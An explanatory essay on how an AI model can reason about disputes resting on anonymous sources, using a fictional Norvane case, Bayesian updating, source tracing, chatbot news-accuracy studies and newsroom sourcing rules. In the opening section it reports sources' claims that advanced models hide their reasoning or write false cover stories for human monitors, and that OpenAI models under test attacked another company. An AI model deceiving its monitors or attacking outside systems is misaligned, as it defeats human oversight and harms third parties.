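# How an AI assistant should reason about breaking disputes built on anonymous secondhand claims

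## Judging a dispute before the facts are in

A breaking dispute is a public quarrel over what happened inside a company, government or other closed group, when few witnesses have spoken under their own names. Readers have to rely mostly on testimony, much of it secondhand, and news organizations often print it without naming the speaker. People now ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini who is right in these disputes. The assistant has to form a judgment from the same limited evidence and word it for someone who may act on it or pass it on.

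On 24 November 2026, for example, Mills wrote for the news site Axios that many employees of the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*, 2026). Mills based the story on "more than two dozen sources", some inside the companies and some outside.

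A reader could not check that central claim, because the story doesn't specify how many of the sources work at each company, how many had used the models themselves, or what share of the staff "many" refers to. Mills quotes a researcher on models learning to trick people but gives neither the researcher's name nor employer. The most alarming technical detail, that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for human monitors, also comes only from the sources. The headline, which calls the models "too powerful to ever release", goes further than the story, in which some insiders think the problem is fixable.

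A reader could check other parts that same morning. Mills quotes a public post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praising his chief scientist's proposal for limits on AI development, and Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, had covered the proposal a day earlier. To check whether the companies struggle to contain their models, a reader could consult OpenAI's own account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable systems, and a July incident had shown that isolated computing environments alone could not hold such models. In that incident, OpenAI models under test attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. In August, OpenAI had already cited the incident as a sign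 of growing risk in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

The existence of stronger unreleased models was also on record, at least for Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described a company report from August on an internal model that Anthropic did not plan to release. Anthropic explained that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never means to sell. It called the model a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, a weaker claim than the November story's "far more powerful", though both descriptions may be accurate because they were made three months apart. The August report supports the claim that such models exist, but not the claim that fear is the reason they haven't been released.

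Some named testimony was consistent with what the unnamed sources said. In September, Fortune (2026) had quoted a speaker, Marks, as saying "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Readers could at least hold Marks accountable for that statement, although he too was describing other people's worry.

About five hours after the Axios story, Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous to release'* (2026) retold it, and the next day Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026) quoted it at length. Both relayed the report without adding observations of their own, so anyone who searched that evening would have found three pages based on one set of interviews. A fair answer then would have been that some staff were very likely seriously worried, that OpenAI itself had documented trouble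 with containment, and that nobody outside could tell how widely employees shared the worry.

### How many people ask

Few people use chatbots for news, but in most places the number is growing. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that weekly use for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year. The University of Oxford says the survey covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Weekly use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest, and only 1% of respondents call AI their main source of news. But 33% of those who use chatbots for news ask them how reliable a news source is, which is close to asking for a verdict on a dispute. Users are also more likely than non-users to trust the news chatbots provide (44% against 17%). Across 27 markets, 9% of respondents use chatbots for news and 4% say they always or often click through to the original source,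 so perhaps half of users or fewer regularly see the original reporting.

Surveys differ a little on whether more Americans are getting news from chatbots. Press Gazette notes that chatbot use for news is not rising in the United States or Britain in the Reuters Institute data. The Pew Research Center did find a rise in the United States. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of adults get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year before. Pew surveyed 5,166 American adults in late August (Atske, 2026, *News Platform Fact Sheet*). The two findings can both be right, because the Reuters Institute measures weekly use and Pew measures use "at least sometimes". In Pew's data, 65% of adults never get news from a chatbot, and 57% of those who ever do say they run into inaccurate information at least sometimes. Use for a particular political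 event is even lower. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) put it at 8% of adults shortly before the November midterms.

### The Norvane case

Real disputes carry real reputations, and their facts can stay hidden for months, so an invented one is easier to reason with. Norvane is a fictional company. One morning a newsletter, citing "two people familiar with the matter", reports that Norvane forced out its chief scientist after skipping a safety test, and that the chief executive knew. The story contains three claims:

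- (A) The chief scientist did not leave by choice.
- (B) Norvane skipped the safety test.
- (C) The chief executive knew that.

By lunchtime a user has pasted the item into an assistant and asked whether it is true.

The assistant needs a way to hold a belief that is neither yes nor no. A credence is the probability someone gives to a claim, from 0 to 100%. Odds express the same thing as a ratio, the chance that the claim is true against the chance that it is false, so a credence of 25% is odds of 1 to 3. Evidence shifts the odds according to its likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, puts these together:

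odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Claim A is that the chief scientist did not leave by choice. Suppose the user knew beforehand only that she had left suddenly, and that companies push the person out in one of every four such departures. The prior odds that she was pushed out are then 1 to 3. Suppose also that the newsletter had a 60% chance of printing this item if Norvane pushed her out, and a 10% chance if she left freely. The likelihood ratio is 60/10, or 6. Multiplying the prior odds by 6 gives odds of 2 to 1, or a credence of about 67%.

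These numbers are only illustrative. Chances of 6% and 1% would have given the same result, because all that matters is how many times more likely the newsletter is to print such a story when it is true than when it is false. A careless newsletter with a 30% chance of printing it when false would bring this ratio down to 2 and the credence to 40%. Anonymity makes the ratio harder for readers to estimate.

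Nobody can grade a single answer of 67% the way one grades a yes or a no. Over many answers, though, two measures are available. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and results: of the claims to which a calibrated assistant gives 70%, about 70% turn out true. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim was true, 0 if false), averaged over claims. Lower is better. Here is how four assistants would score on ten claims, seven of them true:

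| Stated probability | Score on each true claim | Score on each false claim | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for every claim | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.27 |
| 50% for every claim | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% for every claim | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% for the true ones, 20% for the false ones | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The assistant that states 95% throughout leans the right way seven times in ten and still scores worse than one that shrugs at everything. Stating 70% throughout is perfectly calibrated and of little help to the user, since it cannot tell a true claim from a false one. Most of the gain comes from telling them apart, which takes evidence about each claim. (Developers can also use such scores as a training signal.)

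### Two errors and who pays for them

The Brier score penalizes overconfidence equally in either direction, but in a dispute each direction harms different people. If Norvane did run the test, an assistant that repeats the accusation as fact harms the chief executive and the engineers who did the work. It may also harm the chief scientist, if she left freely and future employers think she was forced out. A user who forwards the answer to colleagues loses some credibility when the accusation proves false.

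Dismissing a true accusation harms whoever relies on the untested product, the chief scientist if people wave away her side of the story, and the two sources, who may have risked their jobs to speak. These harms are harder to see because a customer who never learns that Norvane skipped a test has nothing to complain about, while a chief executive who is falsely accused knows it and can complain or sue. An assistant whose makers respond mainly to complaints would therefore probably drift toward dismissing accusations.

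The harm of being wrong should affect how anyone acts on a credence, but not the credence itself. Let F be the harm of treating a claim as true when it is false, and D the harm of treating it as false when it is true. With credence p, treating the claim as true has an expected harm of (1 − p) × F, and treating it as false has an expected harm of p × D, so treating it as true is better once p exceeds F/(F + D). If stating publicly that Norvane skipped the test would do four times as much harm if the claim is false as keeping quiet would do if it is true, the threshold is 80%. For a customer who would suffer a ninth as much harm from postponing installation as an untested product might cause, the threshold is 10%. At a credence of 40% in claim B, an assistant should therefore not state as fact that Norvane skipped the test, but should tell that customer that waiting is sensible.

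Refusing to answer doesn't avoid either error, because it leaves the user with whatever belief they already had. Someone who was 95% sure after reading the newsletter, or who took it for gossip, will still think so. The user will also keep looking elsewhere. Mediaite's *New Poll Suggests Americans Are Shunning AI as a Breaking News Source* reported a 2025 Pew survey in which 36% of American adults said they turn first to a preferred news organization when news breaks, 28% to a search engine and 19% to social media. On the first day of the Norvane story, those places would mostly have the same newsletter item or reports repeating it.

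Chatbots used to decline news questions routinely, often because news sites blocked them. In tests for the Reuters Institute's *‘I’m unable to’* in early 2024, ChatGPT gave no news in a little over half of responses to requests for current headlines, and Google's Bard gave none in 95%. ChatGPT failed to return news 86% of the time for sites that blocked it, compared with 20% for sites that did not.

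Today's assistants search the web and answer such questions, and the way they answer gives a better argument for refusal. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions from same-day BBC reporting. The best scored above 90%. When the questions contained a subtle false premise, models that had scored 88–96% fell to between 19% and 70%, and the most vulnerable one accepted the invented fact 64% of the time. Newer models have since replaced several of these, and every question had a settled answer in a published article, which a live dispute lacks. The weakness still matters because users rarely ask neutral questions. A user who asks "Why did Norvane fire its chief scientist?" has already assumed claim A.

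An assistant should question such premises rather than refuse to answer, although a system that accepts them uncritically might well do less harm by staying silent. The assistant can say that one newsletter, citing two unnamed people, reports that Norvane forced her out, that no one has publicly confirmed this, and that a statement from her or the board would do much to settle it. Refusal is appropriate for some requests, such as one to guess who the two sources are.

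An AI assistant should first split the story into separate claims and trace each to whoever first made it. It should then decide how much weight to give an unnamed person's word, and check how often reports of that kind have proved true. When it combines the reports, it should count copies of a single account once and correct for the slant of the people telling the story. Next, it should consider what silence, denials and missing documents add. Finally, it should word its answer with as much confidence as the evidence allows.

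## Splitting the story into claims and tracing each to its origin

A news item usually makes several claims in a sentence or two, and some are much easier to know than others. The Norvane newsletter makes three, about the ouster (A), the skipped test (B) and what the chief executive knew (C). It also hints that the skipped test was the reason for the ouster (D), by saying that the company forced the chief scientist out "after" skipping it. A user who then asks whether the chief executive is reckless adds a fifth claim (E), which nobody has published.

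A single verdict on the item would treat all five claims as equally likely. But B could be true and D false, for instance if she had been fighting the board over her budget for a year. The assistant should word each claim so that it could be true or false independently of the others, and note whether it concerns an event, a motive or someone's character.

### Events, motives and character

If Norvane ran the test, there should be logs, results and engineers who remember it, so one authentic document could settle claim B. Claim A is a little harder because people pushed out of a company often sign a resignation letter, but a board vote or her own account would be strong evidence. Claim C is about what somebody knew, and a message or meeting minutes could show at least that someone told the chief executive.

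Motives are harder to establish. Only the people who decided to remove the chief scientist know directly why they did it, and they may have reasons to misrepresent their motives. Everyone else infers the motive from timing and remarks. An engineer who watched Norvane cancel the test is an excellent source for claim B but may still be guessing about claim D.

A claim about character sums up how someone behaves on many occasions, so one skipped test can't establish it, even if B and C are both certain. It also involves a value judgment, so two people could agree on every event at Norvane and still disagree about whether "reckless" is fair.

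In *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the standing instructions for one version of its assistant, Anthropic tells Claude to avoid speculating about people's motivations unless someone specifically asks. Users do ask about motives in disputes, so this exception will apply often. The assistant can then name whoever asserted the motive and list the events they inferred it from.

### Filling in the table

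For each claim, the assistant should write down who observed it, who passed it on, and who published it and when. It should mark any of these details it doesn't know.

| Claim | Who observed it | Who passed it on | Who published it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The chief scientist did not leave by choice (event) | Unknown. She would know, and so would whoever told her to go | Two unnamed people; unknown whether either was present | Newsletter, this morning |
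| B. Norvane skipped the safety test (event) | Unknown. The engineers in charge of the test would know | One or both of the two people; unknown which | Newsletter, this morning |
| C. The chief executive knew (knowledge) | Unknown. The chief executive would know, and so would any informant | One or both of the two people; unknown which | Newsletter, this morning |
| D. The test was the reason (motive) | Unknown. Only those who made the decision could know | Unknown; the newsletter only hints at it | Newsletter, this morning, by implication |
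| E. The chief executive is reckless (character) | No single observation would show it | The user | Nobody |

The observer column contains no names. "Familiar with the matter" could describe an engineer who saw the empty test log or a friend in another department who heard about it over lunch. The newsletter also cites its two people for the item as a whole, so a reader can't tell whether both vouch for every part.

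The assistant should leave these gaps visible rather than fill them with the likeliest guess, since they show what to look for next. Here, it should look for anyone who worked on the test, because a document could settle claim B soonest. It should also open the original newsletter if it can, because so far it has only the text the user pasted, which the user may have trimmed or reworded.

### Following citations back to the first report

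In *Rumor Has It*, a study of accuracy in the business press, Ahern and Sosyura looked for the first published report of each of several hundred merger rumors. Their method suits any breaking story. They began with a broad keyword search of the 33 largest US newspapers in Factiva, a news database, and read the results to pick out the rumors. From each article they went back to the one it cited, however small or foreign the outlet, until they reached one that cited no other outlet. Journalists sometimes fail to credit a rival, so the researchers then searched for all coverage of the company from a week before that article onward, in case the rumor had appeared earlier. Where an article gave no source at all, they searched backward for the earliest report.

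The 501 merger rumors in the sample appeared in 2,142 articles, so more than three-quarters of them were not the first report. A user who reads a merger rumor is probably reading a follow-up.

Suppose that by two o'clock the assistant finds three more pages about Norvane. A business site repeats the item and links to the newsletter. An aggregator repeats it and credits the business site. A newspaper credits the newsletter for the ouster but adds that a former engineer told its reporter the test never took place. Claims A and C still trace only to the newsletter. B now has two first reports, because the newspaper's reporter spoke to the engineer, but that engineer could be one of the newsletter's two sources. The assistant should add the newspaper to the row for B and mark the overlap as unknown.

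Ahern and Sosyura's rule leads to the first publication, which is usually one or more steps short of the observer. Before the story reached the newsletter, it passed through two people who can't be found with a search engine, and one of them may have heard it from the other. An assistant should also search places that a newspaper database misses, such as social media posts and leaked staff messages, because disputes inside companies often surface there first.

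Tracing a claim to its origin, even perfectly, confirms only that someone said it. Ahern and Sosyura note that an article about a rumor is literally accurate as long as someone really is discussing the rumor. They used a stricter standard, whether a takeover bid followed within a year, and only about a third of the rumors met it. Similarly, two people may have told the newsletter that Norvane skipped the test when it didn't. An assistant that has only found the original item therefore shouldn't announce that the story "checks out."

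### Circular reporting

Circular reporting, or false confirmation, occurs when a claim seems to come from several sources but goes back to one. American intelligence on Iraq and uranium is a well-documented case. According to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*, the CIA's operations directorate reported on 15 October 2001 that Niger had agreed to ship several tons of uranium to Iraq. On 5 February 2002 it issued a second report with more details, including what it called the "verbatim text" of the agreement. Both reports relied on information from a single foreign intelligence service, widely reported to be Italy's, so the second did not independently confirm the first. The documents describing the deal turned out to be forgeries.

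The February report looked like confirmation because it added detail, but new detail can come from the original source saying more as well as from a second witness. Quoted text can't be treated as independent confirmation either until someone establishes where the document came from. If the newsletter prints part of an internal Norvane memo tomorrow, the assistant should ask whether the same two people supplied it.

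News stories can also cite each other. The newsletter might write the next day that other outlets had "widely reported" the ouster, and link to the business site. Each would then link to the other, and only the publication dates would show that the business site had no source except the newsletter.

### How the search itself fails

Tracing works only if the assistant finds the right pages. Failed searches caused most of the errors that Suzgun and colleagues recorded when they tested six chatbots on same-day BBC news. They classified all 1,497 wrong answers:

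- In 38.8%, the chatbot found nothing relevant, or too little.
- In 32.7%, it found a different source on the same topic, with different details.
- In only 3.3% did it find the right source and misread it.

When they switched web search off for the North American questions, accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points.

Wrong-source errors are hard to notice because the answer matches the page it came from. A BBC Hindi article put India's share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, but the chatbots answered from English pages that put it at 10–12%. In the Norvane case, an assistant might find an article about a test the company passed last year on another product and tell the user that the accusation is false.

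The chatbots' high overall scores are also somewhat inflated, because the chatbots could choose from five possible answers, which people asking about Norvane don't supply. When the researchers repeated one day's questions without options, accuracy dropped from 87% to about 70%.

Chatbots are particularly bad at citing the original report. Every question came from a BBC article, but three of the six chatbots cited the BBC in at most 0.2% of their answers, and Grok 4 had the highest rate, at 28.5%. Suzgun and colleagues think this is partly because the BBC tries to stop AI companies from copying its pages. The chatbots often reached the right answer through other outlets, which is good enough for a question about a sports result but not for tracing a claim to its origin.

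In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported on 1,600 queries to eight AI search tools. The testers pasted in excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results. The AI tools sometimes cited syndicated or copied versions instead, and sometimes invented links. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, found that some claims in chatbot answers came from pages the chatbot had retrieved but didn't cite. If an assistant has read only other accounts of the report where a claim first appeared, it should tell the user so.

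### Checking the user's premise

Suzgun and colleagues asked chatbots a false-premise question about Project 2025, a conservative policy plan for the US government: according to the Heritage Foundation, what percentage of the plan's policies had the White House begun or completed? The BBC article gave 53% but credited the figure to the Center for Progressive Reform. A chatbot that matched the number but ignored its source would get this wrong, and in a dispute, who made a claim often matters more than the number in it.

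The researchers scored separately whether each chatbot noticed the false premise and whether it answered correctly:

| Chatbot | Flagged the false premise | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

Grok 4 often found the correct facts and answered from them without mentioning the question's false assumption. Claude 4.5 Sonnet usually identified the false assumption but often still chose a wrong option. Noticing that a question assumes something false is therefore partly a different skill from finding what is true. The evidence is limited because it covers four models and 100 English questions per model, written over four days.

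In a live dispute, an assistant has to notice the assumption. It can't rely on Grok 4's approach, because there may be no article containing the right answer. Noticing the assumption is also harder than in the experiment, where each false premise contradicted a published article. "Why did Norvane fire its chief scientist?" assumes a firing that is unconfirmed but that no published article contradicts, so a system that looks only for contradictions would accept it. The experiment doesn't measure how often chatbots catch such assumptions.

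The check has to come before the search. Suzgun and colleagues describe models that took the user's version of events as given and then gathered material consistent with it. A query such as "why Norvane fired chief scientist" will mostly return pages that assume a firing, whereas "Norvane chief scientist leaves" leaves room for other accounts. (Users can slant a question in subtler ways too.)

More searching won't necessarily help. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) covers questions with false premises and questions nobody knows the answer to. It describes "search-induced confusion", in which noisy or irrelevant results make a model worse at declining to answer. A model that would correctly reply that nobody knows may attempt an answer when it can search. Three pages repeating the Norvane newsletter could have this effect.

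### When the assistant denies a real event

An assistant can also reject a premise that is true. Early on 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. By 8:35 a.m. Washington time, Garcia Cano and Toropin (2026) had reported the US announcement for the Associated Press. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that the magazine Wired questioned several chatbots hours after the raid. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, answered that credible reporting did not support the user's premise and that such "sensational claims" probably came from misinformation.

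Wired called this "expected behavior", because the training data of the ChatGPT version it used ended in September 2024. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center disagreed. When they asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search. One repeated question can't rule out other causes, such as a quick fix by OpenAI, but it shows that the product could answer correctly when it searched. Perplexity's spokesperson gave a similar explanation, saying that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and put less computing effort into it.

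Perplexity was right to check the premise, but it apparently checked against stale information. A model whose training ended in September 2024 has no memory of a capture in January 2026, whether or not it took place, so the lack of memory has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the model's credence. A surprising claim may deserve a low credence to begin with, but that is a reason to search, not to tell users that someone has misled them.

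Amani and colleagues studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and found that the share of answers involving a web search was rising on all four. But when given the same 1,000 prompts, most of which may not have been about news, GPT-5.3-chat searched for 14% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%. Searching more didn't reliably produce better answers, and Claude's results were mixed.

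The wording of a question can also affect whether a model searches. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) gave five commercial models 200 questions about news from after their training. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for over 90% of them, and Mistral Small for 20%. Scores ranged from −1 to 1, with higher scores for searching and then answering correctly. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83–0.85 when the question contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent", and 0.57–0.58 when it didn't. These are small models, and newer ones may do better. Still, "Did Norvane force out its chief scientist?" contains no such cue, so an assistant should search whenever a question concerns what a company or public figure has done, unless the user clearly means the past.

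Developers have also changed what they tell their models. At first they added single facts. In August, the AI blogger Willison (2026) quoted instructions in which Anthropic tells Claude Opus 5 that the company suspended access to two other Claude models in June, and tells it not to deny this. Willison also notes that the instructions for the earlier Claude 4.6 had to state who the US president was. Such additions cover only the events a developer thinks to include.

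In its September instructions for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic tells the model to neither confirm nor deny claims about events after its training that it can't verify without search, and to direct the user to web search. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company publishes only one version of its instructions, which it uses in some chats with search turned off. The rule suits those chats, though an instruction doesn't show how reliably a model follows it. An assistant without search could still fill in most of the Norvane table from the pasted text. It should then tell the user that it can't confirm that the newsletter published the item or that the chief scientist has left.

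## How much the word of an unnamed source is worth

The assistant has traced claim B, that Norvane skipped the safety test, to two unnamed people. It still has to decide how much their word should change its credence. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about when to believe testimony, which is one person telling another that something is true, in or out of court.

### Trust by default or trust for a reason

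Reductionists hold that a listener needs independent reason to trust a speaker. David Hume wrote in 1748 that our confidence in testimony comes only from observing that people usually tell the truth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* describes a listener who reasons that people like the speaker have generally been reliable about such things, so the speaker is probably reliable now and the claim is probably true. On this view, trust in testimony reduces to perception, memory and inference.

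Anti-reductionists think people may trust by default, unless they have reason to doubt the speaker or the claim. In 1764 Thomas Reid pointed out that if trust came from experience, it would be weakest in childhood, when it is actually strongest. C. A. J. Coady, who named the two camps, argued that nobody has personally checked more than a small fraction of what others have told them, so the evidence Hume relied on doesn't exist. Tyler Burge argued in 1993 that a person is entitled to accept an intelligible statement as true unless there are stronger reasons not to.

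Few philosophers now defend Hume's position in full. Elizabeth Fricker makes the milder claim that listeners should monitor a speaker for signs of dishonesty or incompetence, and that those who don't are gullible. Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson replied that a person can trust by default and still watch for such signs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this dispute may be mostly about labels.

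Jennifer Lackey gives an example in which the source is about as anonymous as a source can be. An alien drops what looks like a diary in English, describing events on its home planet. Lackey thinks it would be irresponsible to believe the diary, because the finder has no reason to think that it really is in English or that the writer was being serious. Defenders of default trust can answer that the finder may believe it until something looks wrong.

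In the Norvane case, a reductionist gets stuck at the second step of the argument because the reader doesn't know what "people like this" are. The two sources could be engineers who ran the lab or former employees with a grudge. But the newsletter has a record, so the reductionist would ask how its earlier scoops turned out. An anti-reductionist would start by believing the story and then look for reasons to doubt it. In a dispute, these usually appear quickly, when the company denies the story or it emerges that someone gains from it. The two views then lead to much the same credence. They differ most in the first hour, before anyone has answered the newsletter, when an anti-reductionist could accept claim B and a reductionist would not.

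An assistant should follow the reductionists on this point. Reid's and Coady's best arguments concern people who cannot check most of what they hear, but an assistant can look up a newsletter's past scoops in seconds. It also gives the same answer to many users, so its mistakes spread further than one reader's would. It still needs some default trust, because it has to take the newsletter's word that the two people exist.

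### What a hidden name takes away

Neither camp's general position explains what changes when the speaker hides. Goldberg (2013), in *Anonymous Assertions*, gave an argument that it changes a good deal:

1. **Asserting something carries a responsibility.** A person should assert only what they have the authority to assert. Philosophers disagree over whether that takes knowledge or just adequate evidence, but every competent speaker understands that some such rule applies. That is why "How do you know?" is a fair reply, and why it would be strange to answer it with a shrug.
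2. **The responsibility alone doesn't justify belief.** Speakers can ignore it. A listener who is justified in believing a speaker must also be someone who would probably have noticed if the speaker had been lying or guessing.
3. **Listeners use information and penalties to close that gap.** They have information about the speaker, the way the speaker said it, the content and the context. They also know that careless speakers can lose trust, status or a job. The pressure on a speaker grows with the severity of the penalty and the chance of getting caught.
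4. **Anonymity removes most of both.** Nobody can penalize a speaker they can't find. The listener can't see a nervous face or look up a career, and is often left with only the content and some background knowledge to compare it with.
5. **Both sides know this.** Even a scrupulous speaker may exaggerate a little when nobody will check. The listener can work that out, and so has a general reason for doubt that only some specific reason for trust can overcome.

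An engineer who tells a friend face to face that Norvane skipped the test may give the friend good reason to believe it. If she posts the same sentence anonymously, she gives a stranger much less reason to believe it, even though she knows just as much.

Goldberg leaves open the possibility that some anonymous claims are credible. A reader who knows the subject may recognize a claim that only an informed person could have made, and a long report gives that reader more chances to catch a mistake. The Norvane item gives the user little to judge by, since it is a single sentence and the user has probably never worked in a safety lab.

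Goldberg's argument is about incentives, and its main example is online comments. Goldberg gives no data on how often anonymous claims are false, and assumes that the penalties an anonymous speaker escapes are penalties for speaking irresponsibly.

### When the truth is what gets people punished

People who tell the truth inside a company often face the heaviest penalties. An Associated Press guide for journalists notes that whistleblowers may risk their jobs, or in some countries their freedom or their lives. It gives Watergate and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib as examples of stories that such sources helped to break. Goldberg accepts this, and calls fear of retribution perhaps the most common innocent reason for staying anonymous.

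Anonymity therefore protects both true and false accusers, and its effect on the evidence depends on how many of each it brings forward. Suppose if Norvane skipped the test, there is a 2% chance that an employee says so publicly by name and a 40% chance that one says so to a reporter anonymously. If Norvane ran the test, the chances of a false accusation are 0.1% by name and 5% anonymously. A named accusation then has a likelihood ratio of 20 and an anonymous one a ratio of 8. If credence in claim B starts at 10%, the named accusation would raise it to 69% and the anonymous one to 47%.

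With these invented numbers, the anonymous accusation is weaker evidence than a named one, as Goldberg would predict, but it is still useful. A reader who considered only named accusations would miss 98 of every 100 cases in which a company had skipped a test.

The source's fear doesn't support the accusation. Norvane would presumably fire an employee for a false leak as readily as for a true one, so a source has reason to be afraid either way. A good reason for staying anonymous removes one ground for suspicion (that the source wants to avoid answering for a lie), but it isn't evidence of what the source saw.

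Some unnamed speakers have no such reason to withhold their names. The Associated Press guide criticizes paid spokespeople who find it inconvenient to be named even when they are giving official information. If one of the newsletter's two people works for a public relations firm, anonymity protects that person from little more than embarrassment.

### The defence of rumour

Some philosophers think that even rumours with no traceable author deserve more credit than they get. David Coady argues that a rumour has to get past many people to spread widely, and that some of them will know enough to stop it if it is false. He therefore counts a rumour's wide spread as evidence that it is true, because many people, including reliable ones, have found it plausible.

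Dentith (2013), in *Have You Heard?*, develops the idea with an office example. Ewan has heard that his boss, Cindy, spent much of a party alone with a colleague, Alice. He doesn't claim to know this, but mentions it to Amanda to see whether it fits with what she knows. If Amanda replies that Cindy was seeing somebody else at the time, Ewan should drop the story. If she remembers seeing the two of them kiss, he has more reason to believe it. Dentith regards this as a kind of fact-checking and distinguishes it from rumour-mongering, which is embellishing a rumour or passing it on without caring whether it is plausible.

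C. A. J. Coady is much less charitable. He points out that a rumour can start from mere speculation, and that the people who pass it on often know they have no competence in the matter.

Which Coady is right depends on whether the people repeating a rumour can tell if it is false. Suppose a rumour that Norvane skipped the test goes round its own laboratory, where each engineer would recognize a false version half the time and not repeat it, but would always pass on a true one. If the engineers judge independently, a false rumour gets past three of them one time in eight, so the rumour's survival has a likelihood ratio of 8. If it instead goes round a social network of people who have never been near the laboratory and can't tell a false version from a true one, the ratio stays at 1 however many of them repeat it.

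Dentith considers a rumour plausible when it doesn't conflict with the hearer's other beliefs. By this standard, strangers who already distrust technology companies will find the Norvane story plausible whether or not it is true. Dentith acknowledges a related difficulty, citing Cass Sunstein's argument that people may ignore contrary evidence when most of their peers accept a rumour. Dentith leaves the question of how often people embellish to social scientists.

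So the defence works for rumours among people who could contradict them. If an assistant learns that a story has circulated for weeks among Norvane's engineers, it should give that some weight, but it should give almost none to the number of times strangers have shared the story. The newsletter item isn't even a rumour by David Coady's definition, which excludes secondhand accounts because they have passed through too few people.

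### What a newsroom can restore

Goldberg defines anonymity in relation to an audience. The newsletter's two sources are anonymous to its readers, but the reporter presumably knows who they are, where they work and how they sounded on the phone. The reporter can also ask how they know what they claim, and can stop taking their calls if they turn out to have lied.

Goldberg uses the term "security wall" for an arrangement in which a person or group hides a speaker's identity, lets through only the claims that deserve it, and takes responsibility for them. Reuters (2015) accepted that responsibility in its handbook, telling its journalists that "we alone are responsible" for the accuracy of information from unnamed sources.

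A source a newsroom vouches for is therefore worth much more than one nobody can identify. The Associated Press bans its journalists from quoting social media posts when they don't know who wrote them, however good the quote is. If an account with no history posted that Norvane skipped the test, an assistant should treat the post mainly as a lead to check.

A newsroom's backing makes up for only part of what readers lose when a source is unnamed. Readers can't examine the source themselves, so they have to assess the newsroom's judgment. If the story is false, the penalties fall mostly on the reporter and the outlet, and only lightly on the source. Readers' protection depends on what the newsroom checks before it publishes.

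### What the rules require

The Associated Press (2024) (AP) allows material from an unnamed source only if it is vital to the report and reporters can't get it any other way. The rules of The Washington Post, as they stood in 2020, and Reuters' *Standards & Values* cover much of the same ground with different degrees of strictness:

| | Associated Press | The Washington Post | Reuters |
|---|---|---|---|
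| Direct knowledge | The source must be in a position to have it | Editors prefer it | A lone source must have it |
| Number of sources | Routinely more than one. One is enough only when an authoritative figure gives information so detailed that its accuracy isn't in question | Preferably two, independent of each other. A document can sometimes serve as the second | Two or more are better. One is enough only in exceptional cases |
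| Check inside the newsroom | A news manager must know the name and approve the material | At least one editor must know the name. Top editors discuss any single-source story | Single-source stories need special authorisation |
| Motive | Reporters describe it to readers when relevant | A 2004 memo told reporters to disclose it | Reporters weigh it, along with the source's record and position |

The BBC puts more emphasis on how serious the accusation is. According to The Trust Project's *British Broadcasting Corporation*, a summary by a consortium of news organizations, the BBC's director of editorial policy considers whether the source is credible and reliable, whether the story matters to the public, and whether journalists have sought a response. The BBC must tell the audience whatever it can safely reveal about the source and make clear that the allegation comes from the source, not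 the BBC. The summary gives no minimum number of sources. It may be out of date, because the BBC replaced its 2019 guidelines in September 2025, according to Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*.

Newsrooms treat opinion from unnamed sources differently. The Associated Press bars both opinion and speculation from them. The Washington Post tells reporters not to publish personal attacks from them, or quotations that only add color. In the Norvane dispute, claims A to C could meet AP's rule because they concern facts. Claim D, that the test was the reason for the ouster, would be speculation unless the source took part in the decision. Claim E, that the chief executive is reckless, is an opinion.

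The rule is harder to apply to a story like the one Axios published in November about employees' fears. Each employee has direct knowledge of their own worry but not of how many colleagues share it, unless someone has run a survey.

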